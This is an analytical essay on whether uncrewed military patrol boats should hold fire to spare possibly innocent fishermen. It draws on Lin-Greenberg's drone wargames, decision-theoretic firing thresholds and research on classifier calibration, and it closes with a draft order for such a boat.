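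Capture can also expose a machine's technology, and the harm depends on what the owner put in it. The RQ-170 probably gave Iran a design to copy. According to the American account, the Dive-LD was an older model that carried no classified sonar or radar. Governments have an obvious reason to play down their losses, but the capture of an ordinary survey drone is unlikely to change a war.

Losing a machine also interrupts its mission. The patrol boat may have been watching a harbour entrance or following a smuggler, and an attacker may care more about stopping that work than about destroying the boat. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that shortages of weapons, including Reapers, had limited the president's military options and appeared to embolden Iran. Interceptor missiles and other munitions were also running short, so the shortage of drones explains only part of that effect.

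The most serious harm is to people who depended on the machine. In June 2026 the US Navy used a Corsair to rescue the crew of an Apache helicopter that had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran*. If Iran had captured that boat the day before, the airmen might have waited longer in the water. The human-life exception would let a Corsair defend itself during a rescue, but not the day before, when nobody yet needed it.

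Losing many machines can shift danger onto crews more gradually, because an air force that runs out of Reaper drones may send pilots instead. Early in the war, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* reported that using Reapers had helped keep crewed fighters from being shot down over Iran, though about ten of the drones had been lost. In April Iran brought down an F-15E fighter. During the effort to rescue its crew, a helicopter was damaged and US forces destroyed two of their own transport aircraft and, according to the Congressional Research Service, four of their own light helicopters. No one launches a rescue like that for a Reaper, so losing a drone does much less harm than losing a crewed aircraft of the same price.

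These consequences suggest different rules for different machines. The case for letting a Saildrone defend itself at the risk of killing fishermen is very weak, because the drone is cheap, holds no secrets and usually protects nobody directly. The case is stronger for an unmanned minesweeper that the navy cannot replace for three years, if ships will need it.

### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Real incidents differ in too many ways to show how much the presence of a crew matters. The Russian jet that Turkey shot down in 2015, for instance, cost more than the drone, and a pilot died. Lin-Greenberg tried to isolate the effect by running the same simulated crisis with and without a crew.

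*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes war games held at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in the autumn of 2017. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussions and then asked every team the same questions.

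The scenario involved two invented countries. Dakastan, an American ally, had a border dispute with Katunia, whose forces used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace. The wreckage fell in Katunia. The teams' scenarios differed only in the type of aircraft and whether anyone died. Four teams heard that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was an MC-12 and that its four crew members had died.

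None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. One chose a single missile site, another chose military hangars in the hope of avoiding casualties, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of the three sent troops into Katunia to recover the remains, and the other asked for their return through diplomats.

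The drone teams still responded. One moved its reconnaissance flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions, escort its drones with fighters and use force if there was another attack. A third proposed a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight to show resolve. The fourth proposed a show of force near the border. Two teams left the wreckage where it was and one asked for it back. The remaining team would have sent a mission to recover or destroy it, but only "if easy".

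Later summaries make the contrast look starker. Lin-Greenberg's 2019 article says that no drone team took steps to recover the wreckage, but omits the conditional plan. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), a report on a talk Lin-Greenberg gave at Boston University, describes the players as senior military officers, although they included enlisted soldiers and a civilian. It also omits the drone teams' milder responses. These matter for the hold-fire rule because they show officers trying to discourage the next attack without starting a war.

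The players' discussions help explain the results. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked where to bury the survivors. One called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". All three teams that had lost a crew talked about weakening Katunia's forces, but none of the four drone teams did. Three of the drone teams did worry about looking weak, as did two of the teams that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg had expected much less of this concern after a drone loss.

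Seven teams are too few for Lin-Greenberg to draw statistical conclusions. Still, if three of the teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. The games were also limited because the players were Americans making recommendations, not politicians facing voters, and Katunia could not respond to what they did. A Predator cost about $4 million and an MC-12 about $17 million, but this difference probably mattered little, as the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the money.

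Lin-Greenberg checked the result by surveying 158 American military officers. They read a similar story and chose from five responses: doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with versions where the pilot was rescued or captured, so deaths cannot be the whole explanation. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crew as more serious even when everyone survives.

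This suggests that losing the patrol boat would put less pressure on its owner to strike back than losing a crew would. In the games, though, nobody had ordered the Predator to let itself be shot down, and that difference could matter. A government that lost a boat because its own rule forbade firing might face angry questions at home about the rule, and the wargames did not test how officers or voters would respond to that.

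In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that incidents involving drones are less likely to grow into wider fighting (summarised in Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). But because leaders see little harm in losing drones, they are readier to use them and to start confrontations. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when failure has milder consequences. The book combines wargames and surveys with historical cases such as the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. Lin-Greenberg thinks a summit between the two countries would probably have gone ahead if the U-2 had been a drone, because no pilot would have been in a Soviet prison.

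Moral hazard could offset some of the hold-fire rule's benefit. Suppose the rule halved the risk to fishermen each time they met a patrol boat, but the navy sent out twice as many boats because losing one no longer caused a crisis. As many fishermen would die as before. The rule might instead lead the navy to send fewer boats into dangerous waters, because it would expect to lose some. Nobody has measured either effect for armed boats.

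### Who dies if the machine fires or waits

When the small boat approaches, the patrol boat can fire or hold fire, and the four people in the small boat may be hostile or innocent. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | The four people are hostile | The four people are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine fires** | The attackers probably die and the machine probably survives. | Four innocent people probably die, and the machine was never in danger. |
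| **The machine holds fire** | The owner may lose the machine. Other people die only if they depended on it. The attackers may die in their own explosion. | Nobody dies and the owner keeps the machine. |

Firing is likely to kill people immediately, whether or not the contact is hostile. Holding fire can kill people only if the contact is hostile and someone needed the machine. The human-life exception covers that case.

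Lin-Greenberg's wargames cover only aircraft that were shot down, not machines that fired by mistake, so they cannot show how a government would respond if an unmanned American boat killed four of its fishermen. The responses of teams that lost a crew give some indication, because that government would also have dead citizens and a rival to blame. But fishermen are not soldiers, and their government might be too weak to retaliate or have reasons to avoid a fight.

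Deaths seem to increase the pressure to retaliate without making retaliation certain. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. Iran did not openly strike back after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. It accepted a ceasefire with Iraq within weeks and took the United States to the International Court of Justice.

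The other side may find it hard to tell whether the machine shot attackers or innocent people. If the patrol boat destroys a real bomb boat before it attacks, the attackers' government can say that the dead were fishermen, and some of its own officials may believe it. The two accounts of the September 2026 strike near Larak Island differ in this way. In the American account, boats were trying to steal a drone, while in the Iranian account, fishermen are missing. Iran's leaders face demands for a response either way. A correct early shot could therefore cause nearly as much trouble between governments as a mistaken one.

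An attack on a boat that was holding its fire is much harder to misrepresent. The owner has lost a machine, but it has a clear grievance and time to decide how to respond. It can also avoid responding. Lin-Greenberg points out that governments can disavow a lost drone more easily than a lost crew, because there are no prisoners or funerals. When Iran captured the Dive-LD, the American spokesman stressed that it was old and defective, which left Washington with little reason to retaliate.

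In a tense crisis, holding fire usually carries less risk of escalation than shooting. This argument for holding fire is weaker once a war has started, because a few more deaths on either side may do little to escalate it.

### An opponent who knows the machine will wait

The main strategic objection to the hold-fire rule is that it could encourage repeated attacks. An opponent who learns that the patrol boat will not shoot first could ram it, tow it away or blow it up, and then do the same to the next one. Each attack might use up a fishing boat and some explosives. The navy would have to keep replacing its boats or leave the area.

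Lin-Greenberg's research supports this objection. He reports that another of his wargames showed leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. Restraint that keeps one incident from escalating can therefore encourage another. A player on one of the drone teams said that an adversary "will take advantage if we don't do anything". The Black Sea collision and Iran's repeated attempts to take American sea drones look like this kind of probing, although Iran made such attempts in wartime as well as in peace.

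But these cases do not show how many machines would be lost because of the hold-fire rule. The Saildrones could not shoot, and a Reaper allowed to shoot first would rarely have found a hidden missile launcher in time. Permission to fire early helps mainly against attackers who must come close, such as people in small boats. Unlike the Saildrones, the patrol boat could still return fire under the rule, so anyone who shoots at it, and probably anyone who tries to ram it and fails, would be risking their life. The boat would be most vulnerable to attackers who can destroy it in one blow.

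The likely scale of the losses matters too. If an opponent destroyed 20 Corsair-priced boats a year, replacing them would cost about $30 million, the price of one cheap Reaper. A rich navy could pay that indefinitely to avoid killing fishermen, but a small coastguard with four boats could not.

Supporters of the rule can offer several ways to limit the losses, most obviously retaliating later, after finding out who was responsible. A government can then choose a target where it is less likely to kill civilians, as the United States did in 2019 with its cyberattack on Iran. It could also seize a ship or impose sanctions. Waiting gives the government more time to decide whether to use force than the few seconds the patrol boat has to assess the intentions of four people.

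A threat to retaliate for the loss of a machine is hard to make believable. Lin-Greenberg found that officers do not want to fight over a machine, and an opponent may have noticed this too. The destruction of the five tankers shows that the United States will sometimes retaliate for an attack that hurt nobody, but in that case the target was a crewed warship. To protect its machines this way, a government would have to announce that it would respond to attacks on them and then do so more than once. It would also have to stay within the law, which does not let states use force simply as punishment. If it answered every lost patrol boat with an air strike, it would lose much of the calm that makes unmanned boats attractive in a crisis.

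Repeated attacks also make an opponent easier to identify. If the same armed group destroys three patrol boats in a month, the navy can declare it hostile, which allows its boats to attack any members they have positively identified. This would limit what the group could do openly, but it would not help against attackers who pose as fishermen.

Escorts worked in 2022, when the arrival of the Thunderbolt and a helicopter was enough to make an Iranian crew release a Saildrone. But a warship guarding a small drone for four hours cannot do anything else, and its sailors face the danger that the unmanned boat was supposed to spare them. If the escort is close enough for an explosion to reach it, the human-life exception applies, and the unmanned boat may again fire at people who could be fishermen.

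Escorts can also defeat the purpose of the rule. In the strike near Larak Island, the Saildrone had no gun, so other American forces destroyed the two boats to save it. The rule restricts only shots that a machine fires "merely to save itself", so it would not stop a helicopter or another drone from firing on the machine's behalf. A government that wanted to protect fishermen would have to forbid anyone to kill an ambiguous contact merely to save a machine.

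Making capture worthless is a more promising reply to seizures. The navy can encrypt a boat's data, have the boat erase it when someone climbs aboard, and leave secret equipment off boats that it may lose. These measures would have helped with the cameras that went missing in 2022, but much less with the RQ-170, whose shape and materials were valuable in themselves. If people are on board, a boat that scuttles itself should do so by flooding, not with an explosive charge. Setting off a charge would be using lethal force, just as shooting them would be, and they might be fishermen who thought the boat was abandoned.

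Keeping the rule secret might delay the problem. The US Navy already withholds its examples of hostile intent at sea, and an opponent who doesn't know what an unmanned boat will do may keep its distance. But the opponent can find out by sending boats closer each week, and it may pay or force real fishermen to go first. Secrecy would also prevent the navy from telling fishermen that its boats will not shoot them for having a broken radio.

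Using cheaper machines reduces the cost of losing one, and the US military wants them for its own reasons. The Pentagon plans to replace the Reaper with less expensive armed drones, and Janes quotes Niemi as saying that the Air Force needs aircraft that are "more attritable", meaning easier to afford to lose. If a navy's boats are cheap, an opponent gains little from each attack and the navy has less reason to shoot. But cheap boats may also invite more attacks, because the opponent will expect an even milder response. The navy would need enough spare boats to keep patrolling while it decided how to respond.

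Some jobs need an expensive machine, however, because a cheap boat cannot carry the sonar and equipment of a large minesweeper or the missiles of an unmanned frigate. An opponent would attack the expensive vessels first. Lin-Greenberg expects governments to respond more forcefully to drone losses once the losses seriously weaken their forces, which will happen sooner in countries with small fleets. A navy with only two unmanned minesweepers might reach that point after losing one. Such a navy would do better to keep them away from crowded fishing grounds, or send cheap boats ahead to inspect whoever approaches, than to rely on the hold-fire rule alone.

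## How certain a machine should be before it fires

If a navy lets its patrol boat fire early in some cases, it has to decide how likely an attack must be before the boat fires. That probability, called the firing threshold, depends on how bad it would be to shoot innocent people and how bad it would be to let an attack through.

### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile. Let C be the harm of shooting an innocent contact, and L the harm prevented by shooting a hostile one. The expected harm of firing is (1 − p) × C, because the contact is innocent with probability 1 − p. The expected harm of holding fire is p × L. Firing has the lower expected harm only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

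p > C / (C + L)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applied the same principle to classification software, which should estimate the probability of each class and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces a legal version to John Kaplan, who calculated in 1967 that if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be 91 percent sure before it convicts. Jellema applies the formula to detaining people for crimes they may commit in future. This is similar to judging hostile intent, because in both cases people suffer for something they have not yet done.

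These patrol-boat figures are invented and measure harm in deaths. Shooting four fishermen gives C = 4. If the boat had a crew of five and a successful attack would kill them all, L would be 5 and the threshold 4/9, or 44 percent. With nobody aboard, L is the own-loss value, the weight the navy gives to the machine's destruction. If the navy values the machine at half a life, L is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 89 percent. An own-loss value of zero gives a threshold of 100 percent, which no probability can exceed, so this is the strict hold-fire rule.

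Under their threshold, the crew could fire even when the four people were more likely innocent than hostile. Many people would reject that, and it fits poorly with the legal requirement of a reasonable belief. Someone who thinks killing an innocent person is twice as bad as failing to save one could double C, which raises the thresholds to 62 percent for the crew and 94 percent for the machine.

Other costs can move the threshold a long way:

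| Invented case | C | L | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of five aboard | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Nobody aboard, machine valued at half a life | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
| The same machine, carrying technology whose capture would cost another 1.5 lives | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| The same machine without that technology, if a mistaken shot has a 1% chance of starting a clash that kills 200 | 6 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Both the technology and the risk of a clash | 6 | 2 | 75% |
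| Own-loss value of zero | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The formula ignores any harm done by shooting real attackers. Jellema describes a long dispute in criminal law about this simplification. Proposals that treated a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal still gave thresholds for conviction from 55 to 95 percent, depending on how they valued correct verdicts.

The simplification is reasonable if the attackers would die in their own explosion anyway. If they only want to steal the patrol boat, shooting kills four people who would otherwise live. Suppose the navy gives each thief's life a quarter of the usual weight. Shooting all four then counts as losing one life to save a machine worth half a life, so the navy should not do it even when it is certain they are thieves. The same conclusion follows if a correct early shot is as likely to start a clash as a mistaken one, which is plausible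 when the other government insists that the dead were fishermen. So a navy could give its machines some value and still conclude that they should never fire merely to save themselves.

### When attackers are rare

The threshold applies to the probability that a boat is hostile, given both the evidence and the base rate of attackers among the boats the machine meets. Suppose one boat in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches every attacker but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless boats. Among 1,000 boats, it would flag one attacker and about ten harmless boats, so each flagged boat would have only a 9 percent chance of being hostile.

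The strength of evidence is easiest to express as a likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) describes as how strongly information supports one hypothesis over another. If 90 percent of attackers ignore a radio call and 9 percent of fishermen do, silence has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. The odds start at 999 to 1 against an attack. The crewed boat may fire once the odds reach 4 to 5 in favour, so it needs evidence with a ratio of about 800 to 1. The machine valued at half a life needs odds of 8 to 1 in favour, so its evidence must reach about 8,000 to 1.

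If the odds of an attack start at 1 to 1,000, three independent signs that each favour hostility by 10 to 1 combine to 1,000 to 1 and raise the probability of an attack to 50 percent. At that level the crew may fire but the machine may not. A fourth such sign raises the probability to 91 percent, which is high enough for the machine to fire.

But the signs may not be independent. A fisherman who has fallen asleep with the engine running will ignore the radio and the horn and hold his course. These three warning signs all have the same cause, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one. If together they raise the odds of an attack only tenfold, the probability of an attack is about 1 percent.

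Training data can hide the same problem. Real attacks are scarce, so developers may train the software on equal numbers of attackers and fishermen. A reported 99.9 percent probability of attack would then mean that the evidence favors an attack by about 1,000 to 1. At sea, where attackers are much rarer than in the training data, the same evidence amounts to a 50 percent chance of an attack. Elkan recommends learning from the data as given, then using the estimated probabilities to calculate the decision in a separate step. For the patrol boat, someone would also have to correct the estimates for how rare attackers are at sea.

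Nobody is likely to know the base rate well, because nobody can count the attackers who turn back, as at the Afghan checkpoints. The rate also changes. If intelligence suggests that one boat in ten is hostile, the crew needs evidence of only about 7 to 1, so an unanswered radio call is enough. The machine needs 72 to 1, which takes two such signs. An officer who can raise the estimated base rate therefore has as much influence over who dies as whoever sets the own-loss value. Before the Kabul strike of 2021, a reasonable warning of another attack made an ordinary car look much more suspicious.

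### What another look is worth

Waiting usually brings more evidence. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) starts from the well-known result in detection theory that the chance of an error falls as observations accumulate. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald turned this into a procedure called a sequential test, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes. The designer sets two limits in advance. Evidence above the upper limit settles the question one way, evidence below the lower limit settles it the other way, and anything in between requires another observation.

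A sequential test can need up to 50 percent fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test that performs similarly, according to *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026). With a sequential test, the patrol boat could dismiss an obvious ferry at once and spend its time on the small boat.

The upper limit also restricts how many harmless boats the machine can fire on. If it fires only when the evidence reaches 8,000 to 1, at most one harmless boat in 8,000 will reach that limit, however long the machine watches. With the crew's limit of 800 to 1, up to ten in 8,000 could. These guarantees hold only if the machine measures the strength of the evidence correctly.

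The threshold formula is accurate only at the last moment, when the choice is to fire now or never. Suppose the probability of an attack is 90 percent, above the threshold for both a crewed boat and an unmanned one. Waiting ten more seconds would show that half of all innocent boats are harmless, but a quarter of attackers would strike in that time. Waiting would save an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 innocent lives. The crewed boat's expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 0.25 × 5 = 1.1 lives, so the crew should fire. The unmanned boat's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.11, so the machine should wait, even though the probability is above its threshold.

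The extra time may be short. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. If a crew had to stop a suspected bomb boat 500 metres away to be safe from the blast, a machine that let it come alongside would gain only about half a minute. That is enough for another call and a sharp turn to see whether the boat follows. Retreating early or sending a cheap drone ahead to look would gain more time.

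More observations help only if they add new information. Ten pictures from a camera with salt on its lens all have the same flaw. The Predator crew in Uruzgan watched for hours and only grew more confident in a mistake. The machine should use the extra time to do something that attackers and fishermen would probably respond to differently, such as change its own course.

### Declining to classify

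Recognition software often has to choose among the labels it knows, even when none fits. Designers can let it abstain instead. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) describes software that identifies diatoms, a kind of microscopic algae. It names the specimens it is confident about and passes the others to a taxonomist. The designers set the confidence threshold to keep the error rate among the automatic answers below a chosen target.

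To make fewer errors, a machine usually has to abstain more often, a trade-off that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) gives the classic way to balance the two, Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available action is greater than the loss from abstaining.

Software that identifies diatoms can leave an uncertain specimen for a taxonomist, but a small boat keeps approaching while a patrol boat's software waits for an operator. If no operator answers, the software can decline to identify the small boat, but the patrol boat must still either fire or hold fire, and its orders must specify which. For an uncrewed patrol boat that protects nobody, holding fire is the obvious choice, because the most that can be lost is the patrol boat itself.

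Abstaining works only if the software detects that something is unfamiliar, and it may not. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that a standard classifier divides its confidence among the labels it was trained on, so an unfamiliar aircraft that resembles a familiar one can get a very high score. They looked at aircraft types that were missing from the training data but that the classifier labelled with at least 90 percent confidence. With an older image model, the system accepted 48 percent of these as known types. With a stronger image model, it identified familiar aircraft much better but accepted 87 percent of its confident mistakes.

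Their own method checks whether the aircraft is similar enough to known examples of the type the classifier chose. This reduced the figure to 7 percent, but the system then rejected about 70 percent of the aircraft it should have recognised. That rejection rate could be acceptable for a patrol boat alone at sea, since most rejections would only make it hold fire. It would be a serious weakness in a machine guarding a crewed ship, which might fail to recognise a real attacker in time.

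### When the probabilities are wrong

A firing threshold is useful only if the machine's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the contacts it rates as 90 percent likely to be hostile really are. If only 70 percent are, software that follows its threshold correctly will still do much more harm than good, because per shot, on average, it kills 1.2 innocent people to save machines worth 0.35 lives.

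Calibration tends to get worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured it in object detectors for self-driving cars. In ordinary conditions, a camera-based detector's confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. When the researchers corrupted the images to imitate problems such as snow and excessive brightness, the gap grew to 13.0 points. For a detector using lidar, which measures distance with lasers, the gap grew from 15.5 to 22.5 points.

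Recalibrating the detectors on separate data helped. The best standard method reduced the camera detector's gap to 3.0 points in ordinary conditions, but only to 7.4 in corrupted ones. The researchers' method, which also accounts for how unfamiliar each object looks, reduced the gap in corrupted conditions to 7.2. That is still a large error for a machine with a threshold of 89 percent, because the true probability could be 82 percent, and firing would then do more expected harm than holding fire.

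Results for ships are more worrying. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues trained software on radar images from one satellite system and tested it on images from another (*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, 2026). One model correctly labelled 99.76 percent of the cargo ships but none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Its overall accuracy was still 64 percent, because most of the ships were cargo ships. A navy that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that its software recognised no fishing vessels.

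Awais and colleagues also left fishing vessels out of the training data and tested whether they could be identified as unfamiliar by the classifier's low confidence. On one dataset, the best of six models scored 42 percent, where guessing scores 50. On the other, the best score was 75 percent. Measuring how far each image was from familiar examples worked better, with best scores of 66 and 83 percent. The researchers advise against accepting or rejecting a label based on the classifier's confidence alone. A patrol boat's cameras would capture more than a satellite does, and better training might help, but a navy would need evidence from its own boats in its own waters.

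Ambiguous contacts also make software harder to calibrate. Suppose ten officers watch a recording of the small boat, and seven call it hostile. If the training data records only the majority view, the software learns that the right answer was "hostile". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that calibrating software on majority votes leaves it overconfident, and that the error grows as people disagree more. In a simple simulation with a group of ambiguous cases, on which opinion split 70 to 30, the usual correction reduced the error measured against majority votes from 3.3 to 1.1 percent but raised the error measured against the real split from 6.3 to 9.6 percent.

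The difference could decide whether the patrol boat fires. With an 89 percent threshold, it would hold fire if its software put the chance that a boat was hostile at 70 percent, but it would shoot if the software had learned to treat similar cases as certain. Tao and colleagues greatly reduced the error by training on the whole range of answers, and training on one randomly chosen answer per image worked about as well. But if seven out of ten officers call a boat hostile, the chance that it is hostile may not be 70 percent, because the officers may share a bias. Where the navy later learned who was aboard, it should train the software on that information instead of the officers' answers.

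A navy could also require more confidence in the probability. Jellema discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Fredrick Vars that a court should be 90 percent confident that a person's chance of reoffending is at least 50 percent. For one assessment tool, that meant requiring a predicted risk of 65 percent. Similarly, the navy could allow the patrol boat to fire only if the lowest plausible estimate was above 89 percent. This is a sensible precaution against known errors, but it does not help with conditions nobody tested.

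### Deceiving the sensors

An attacker, unlike snow, may deliberately try to fool a camera. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, includes electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to mislead software) among the problems such systems must withstand. Many deceptions at sea would be simpler. Attackers can pose as a fishing crew by hanging out nets, travelling at fishing speed and answering the radio politely.

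An opponent who knows roughly what the software looks for can try to stay below any firing threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch attackers who behave like fishermen would mean shooting more people, most of them real fishermen. Good calibration on last year's contacts also offers little protection, because attackers can change their behaviour afterwards.

An opponent may also want the machine to shoot innocent people. It could jam a fishing boat's radio, broadcast a false identity for it, or pay its owner to deliver a parcel to the patrol boat at full speed. The resulting deaths would embarrass the navy at almost no risk to the opponent. The strict hold-fire rule protects well against this trick, because the machine would not fire to save itself on the basis of suspicious behaviour alone. The opponent would have to fake a hostile act or a threat to people, which is harder but still possible.

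### Putting a price on lives

Many people will object to any formula that compares fishermen with a boat, and the value assigned to losing the machine can make the comparison look absurd. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million or more when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, a $1.5 million Corsair drone boat is worth 0.15 lives, so the threshold for firing is 96 percent certainty when four people are in danger. A $50 million Reaper is worth five lives, so its threshold is 44 percent, the same as for the crew of five.

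That result is a good reason not to use a machine's price. Regulators use such figures to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks to many people, not whom the government may kill to save money. Someone who thinks nobody may kill to protect property can accept that a Reaper is valuable and still set its own-loss value to zero.

Supporters of a threshold can reply that a navy implicitly sets a number even if it refuses to write one down. If it lets the machine kill four people at 90 percent certainty to save itself, it is treating the machine as worth at least 0.44 lives. At 99 percent, the figure is 0.04. Militaries already use numbers for civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which US forces use as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. But a navy could accept a limit on the civilian harm an attack may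 do without agreeing that its equipment is worth a fraction of someone's life.

Even people who accept such comparisons may disagree about the numbers. Jellema cites a study in which psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients compared restraining someone unnecessarily with failing to restrain someone who needed it. The median patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain, which gives a threshold of 99 percent in the formula. The median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints, which gives 13 percent. Fishermen and naval officers might disagree as widely, and the officers would write the orders.

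Whoever sets the value a weapon places on avoiding its own loss could also change it without attracting much notice. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated autonomous weapon that becomes more likely to engage as its designers give more weight to protecting their own force. A navy running short of patrol boats might similarly raise the own-loss value. Developers could also set such a value by accident if they penalised the software during training for losing the machine.

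### A threshold or an absolute rule

To choose between a flexible standard and a fixed one, Jellema follows the legal scholar Erik Lillquist in asking whether the right threshold varies widely between cases and whether the people applying it would often get it wrong. For detaining dangerous offenders, Jellema finds that reasonable assumptions can give thresholds from 9 to 91 percent, which favours flexibility. For a cheap patrol boat that protects nobody, nearly all reasonable assumptions give a very high threshold or rule out firing entirely, and the software's errors may be larger than the differences between these results.

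The threshold also risks a larger loss. With an own-loss value of half a life, it can lose four lives in one encounter, while the strict rule can lose at most the equivalent of half a life. If the machine estimates a 95 percent chance of an attack, firing reduces the expected loss by 0.28 lives if the estimate is right, but increases it by 0.18 if the true chance is 85 percent. The navy would need very reliable probabilities to benefit much from the threshold, so the strict rule is the better choice for cheap boats.

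The case for accepting destruction is weaker for a minesweeper that a navy cannot replace for three years. A certainty threshold for firing would let the navy account for the people whom the ship's loss might endanger later. But somebody would have to estimate how many sailors the ship might save, and a captain who wants to keep the ship has an incentive to overestimate.

The human-life exception still needs a threshold, and the formula can set it alarmingly low. If a ship with 100 people is close behind the patrol boat and the attack would kill them all, L is 100 and the threshold is 4 percent, so the machine could fire on a boat that was 96 percent likely to be carrying fishermen. Even if only one attacker in ten would reach the ship, the threshold would be 29 percent.

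Jellema faces a similar problem with preventive detention. When the first set of values gives a threshold of 10 percent, Jellema calls this far too low and revises the values until the answer is about 50 percent. Adjusting values and conclusions until they fit is an accepted method in philosophy, but the formula then cannot settle the question alone. A navy should set a minimum probability for firing to protect people, whatever the calculation gives. A reasonable minimum, though still a permissive one, would be to require that an attack be more likely than not.

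The strict rule removes the need to put a value on the machine's own loss, but it still depends on probabilities. The machine must judge whether a flash was gunfire and whether people are in danger, and the navy must decide how sure the machine has to be of each before it fires.

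## Writing the rule into orders and software

The strict hold-fire rule must be written both as an order a commander can sign and as conditions the patrol boat's software can check. Leys proposed the closest thing to a ready-made version, in which a swarm of autonomous weapons in a crisis would have to absorb the first attack before firing back, unless waiting would endanger people.

### Absorbing the first blow

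A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, such as the roughly 100 small Perdix drones that the US military released from fighter jets in a test. A swarm can carry on after losing some members, so Leys argues that waiting does it little harm.

In one of Leys's two examples, drones patrolling a disputed border detect that an anti-aircraft missile's radar has locked on to them, and calculate that a missile would destroy 5 to 10 percent of the swarm. They may take evasive action, but they may not fire at the missile or its launch site until the missile has exploded. In the other, a child points what looks like a rocket-propelled grenade launcher at the drones. A human pilot would have to choose between killing the child and risking death, a choice the swarm doesn't face because it isn't alive.

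When a missile is launched at the drones, Leys's rule is stricter than the strict hold-fire rule. The launch is a hostile act, so the strict hold-fire rule would let the drones fire at the launch site as soon as they detected it. They could also shoot down the missile. Leys would make them wait for the explosion, partly because damage proves that an attack took place and lets the drones match their response to the harm. Those are good reasons to wait before firing at the people who launched the missile, but weak reasons to wait before shooting down the missile itself, which has nobody aboard.

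In the example of the child, Leys's rule stops protecting the child once the child fires and destroys one drone, because the swarm has then taken the first hit. The ordinary requirement of necessity should still stop the other drones from killing the child, because a child holding an empty launcher is no threat until someone reloads it. An order should therefore allow return fire only while an attack continues or another is about to follow.

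Much of Leys's argument about cost fails for a single patrol boat. A swarm of 100 drones that loses ten still has 90 to record the attack and fire back. A lone boat destroyed by explosives can't use permission to fire back afterwards. A navy with 20 boats could treat its fleet as a slow swarm, since losing one boat is a 5 percent loss, but the other 19 may be hours away. The case for making a lone boat wait has to rest on the fact that nobody is aboard and on how easily the navy can replace it.

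### An order for the patrol boat

A commander could sign something like this:

1. The patrol boat will report any unidentified contact that approaches it, and will keep sending the contact's track, images and other sensor readings to the operator.
2. It will warn the contact by radio in the local languages, and by light, horn and loudspeaker.
3. It will change course and speed, and record whether the contact follows.
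4. It may use non-lethal means, such as a water cannon or a line that fouls propellers, if they are unlikely to sink the contact or seriously injure anyone.
5. If the contact keeps following, the patrol boat will withdraw, staying away from people whom an explosion could hurt.
6. It will not use lethal force against the contact to prevent the damage, capture or destruction of itself or any other unmanned system. It will accept its own loss.
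7. If loss appears likely, it will send its remaining records ashore and erase its codes and secret data. It may flood itself to prevent capture, but only if this endangers nobody.
8. Paragraph 6 does not apply when the contact commits a hostile act and return fire is still necessary, or when the human-life exception applies.

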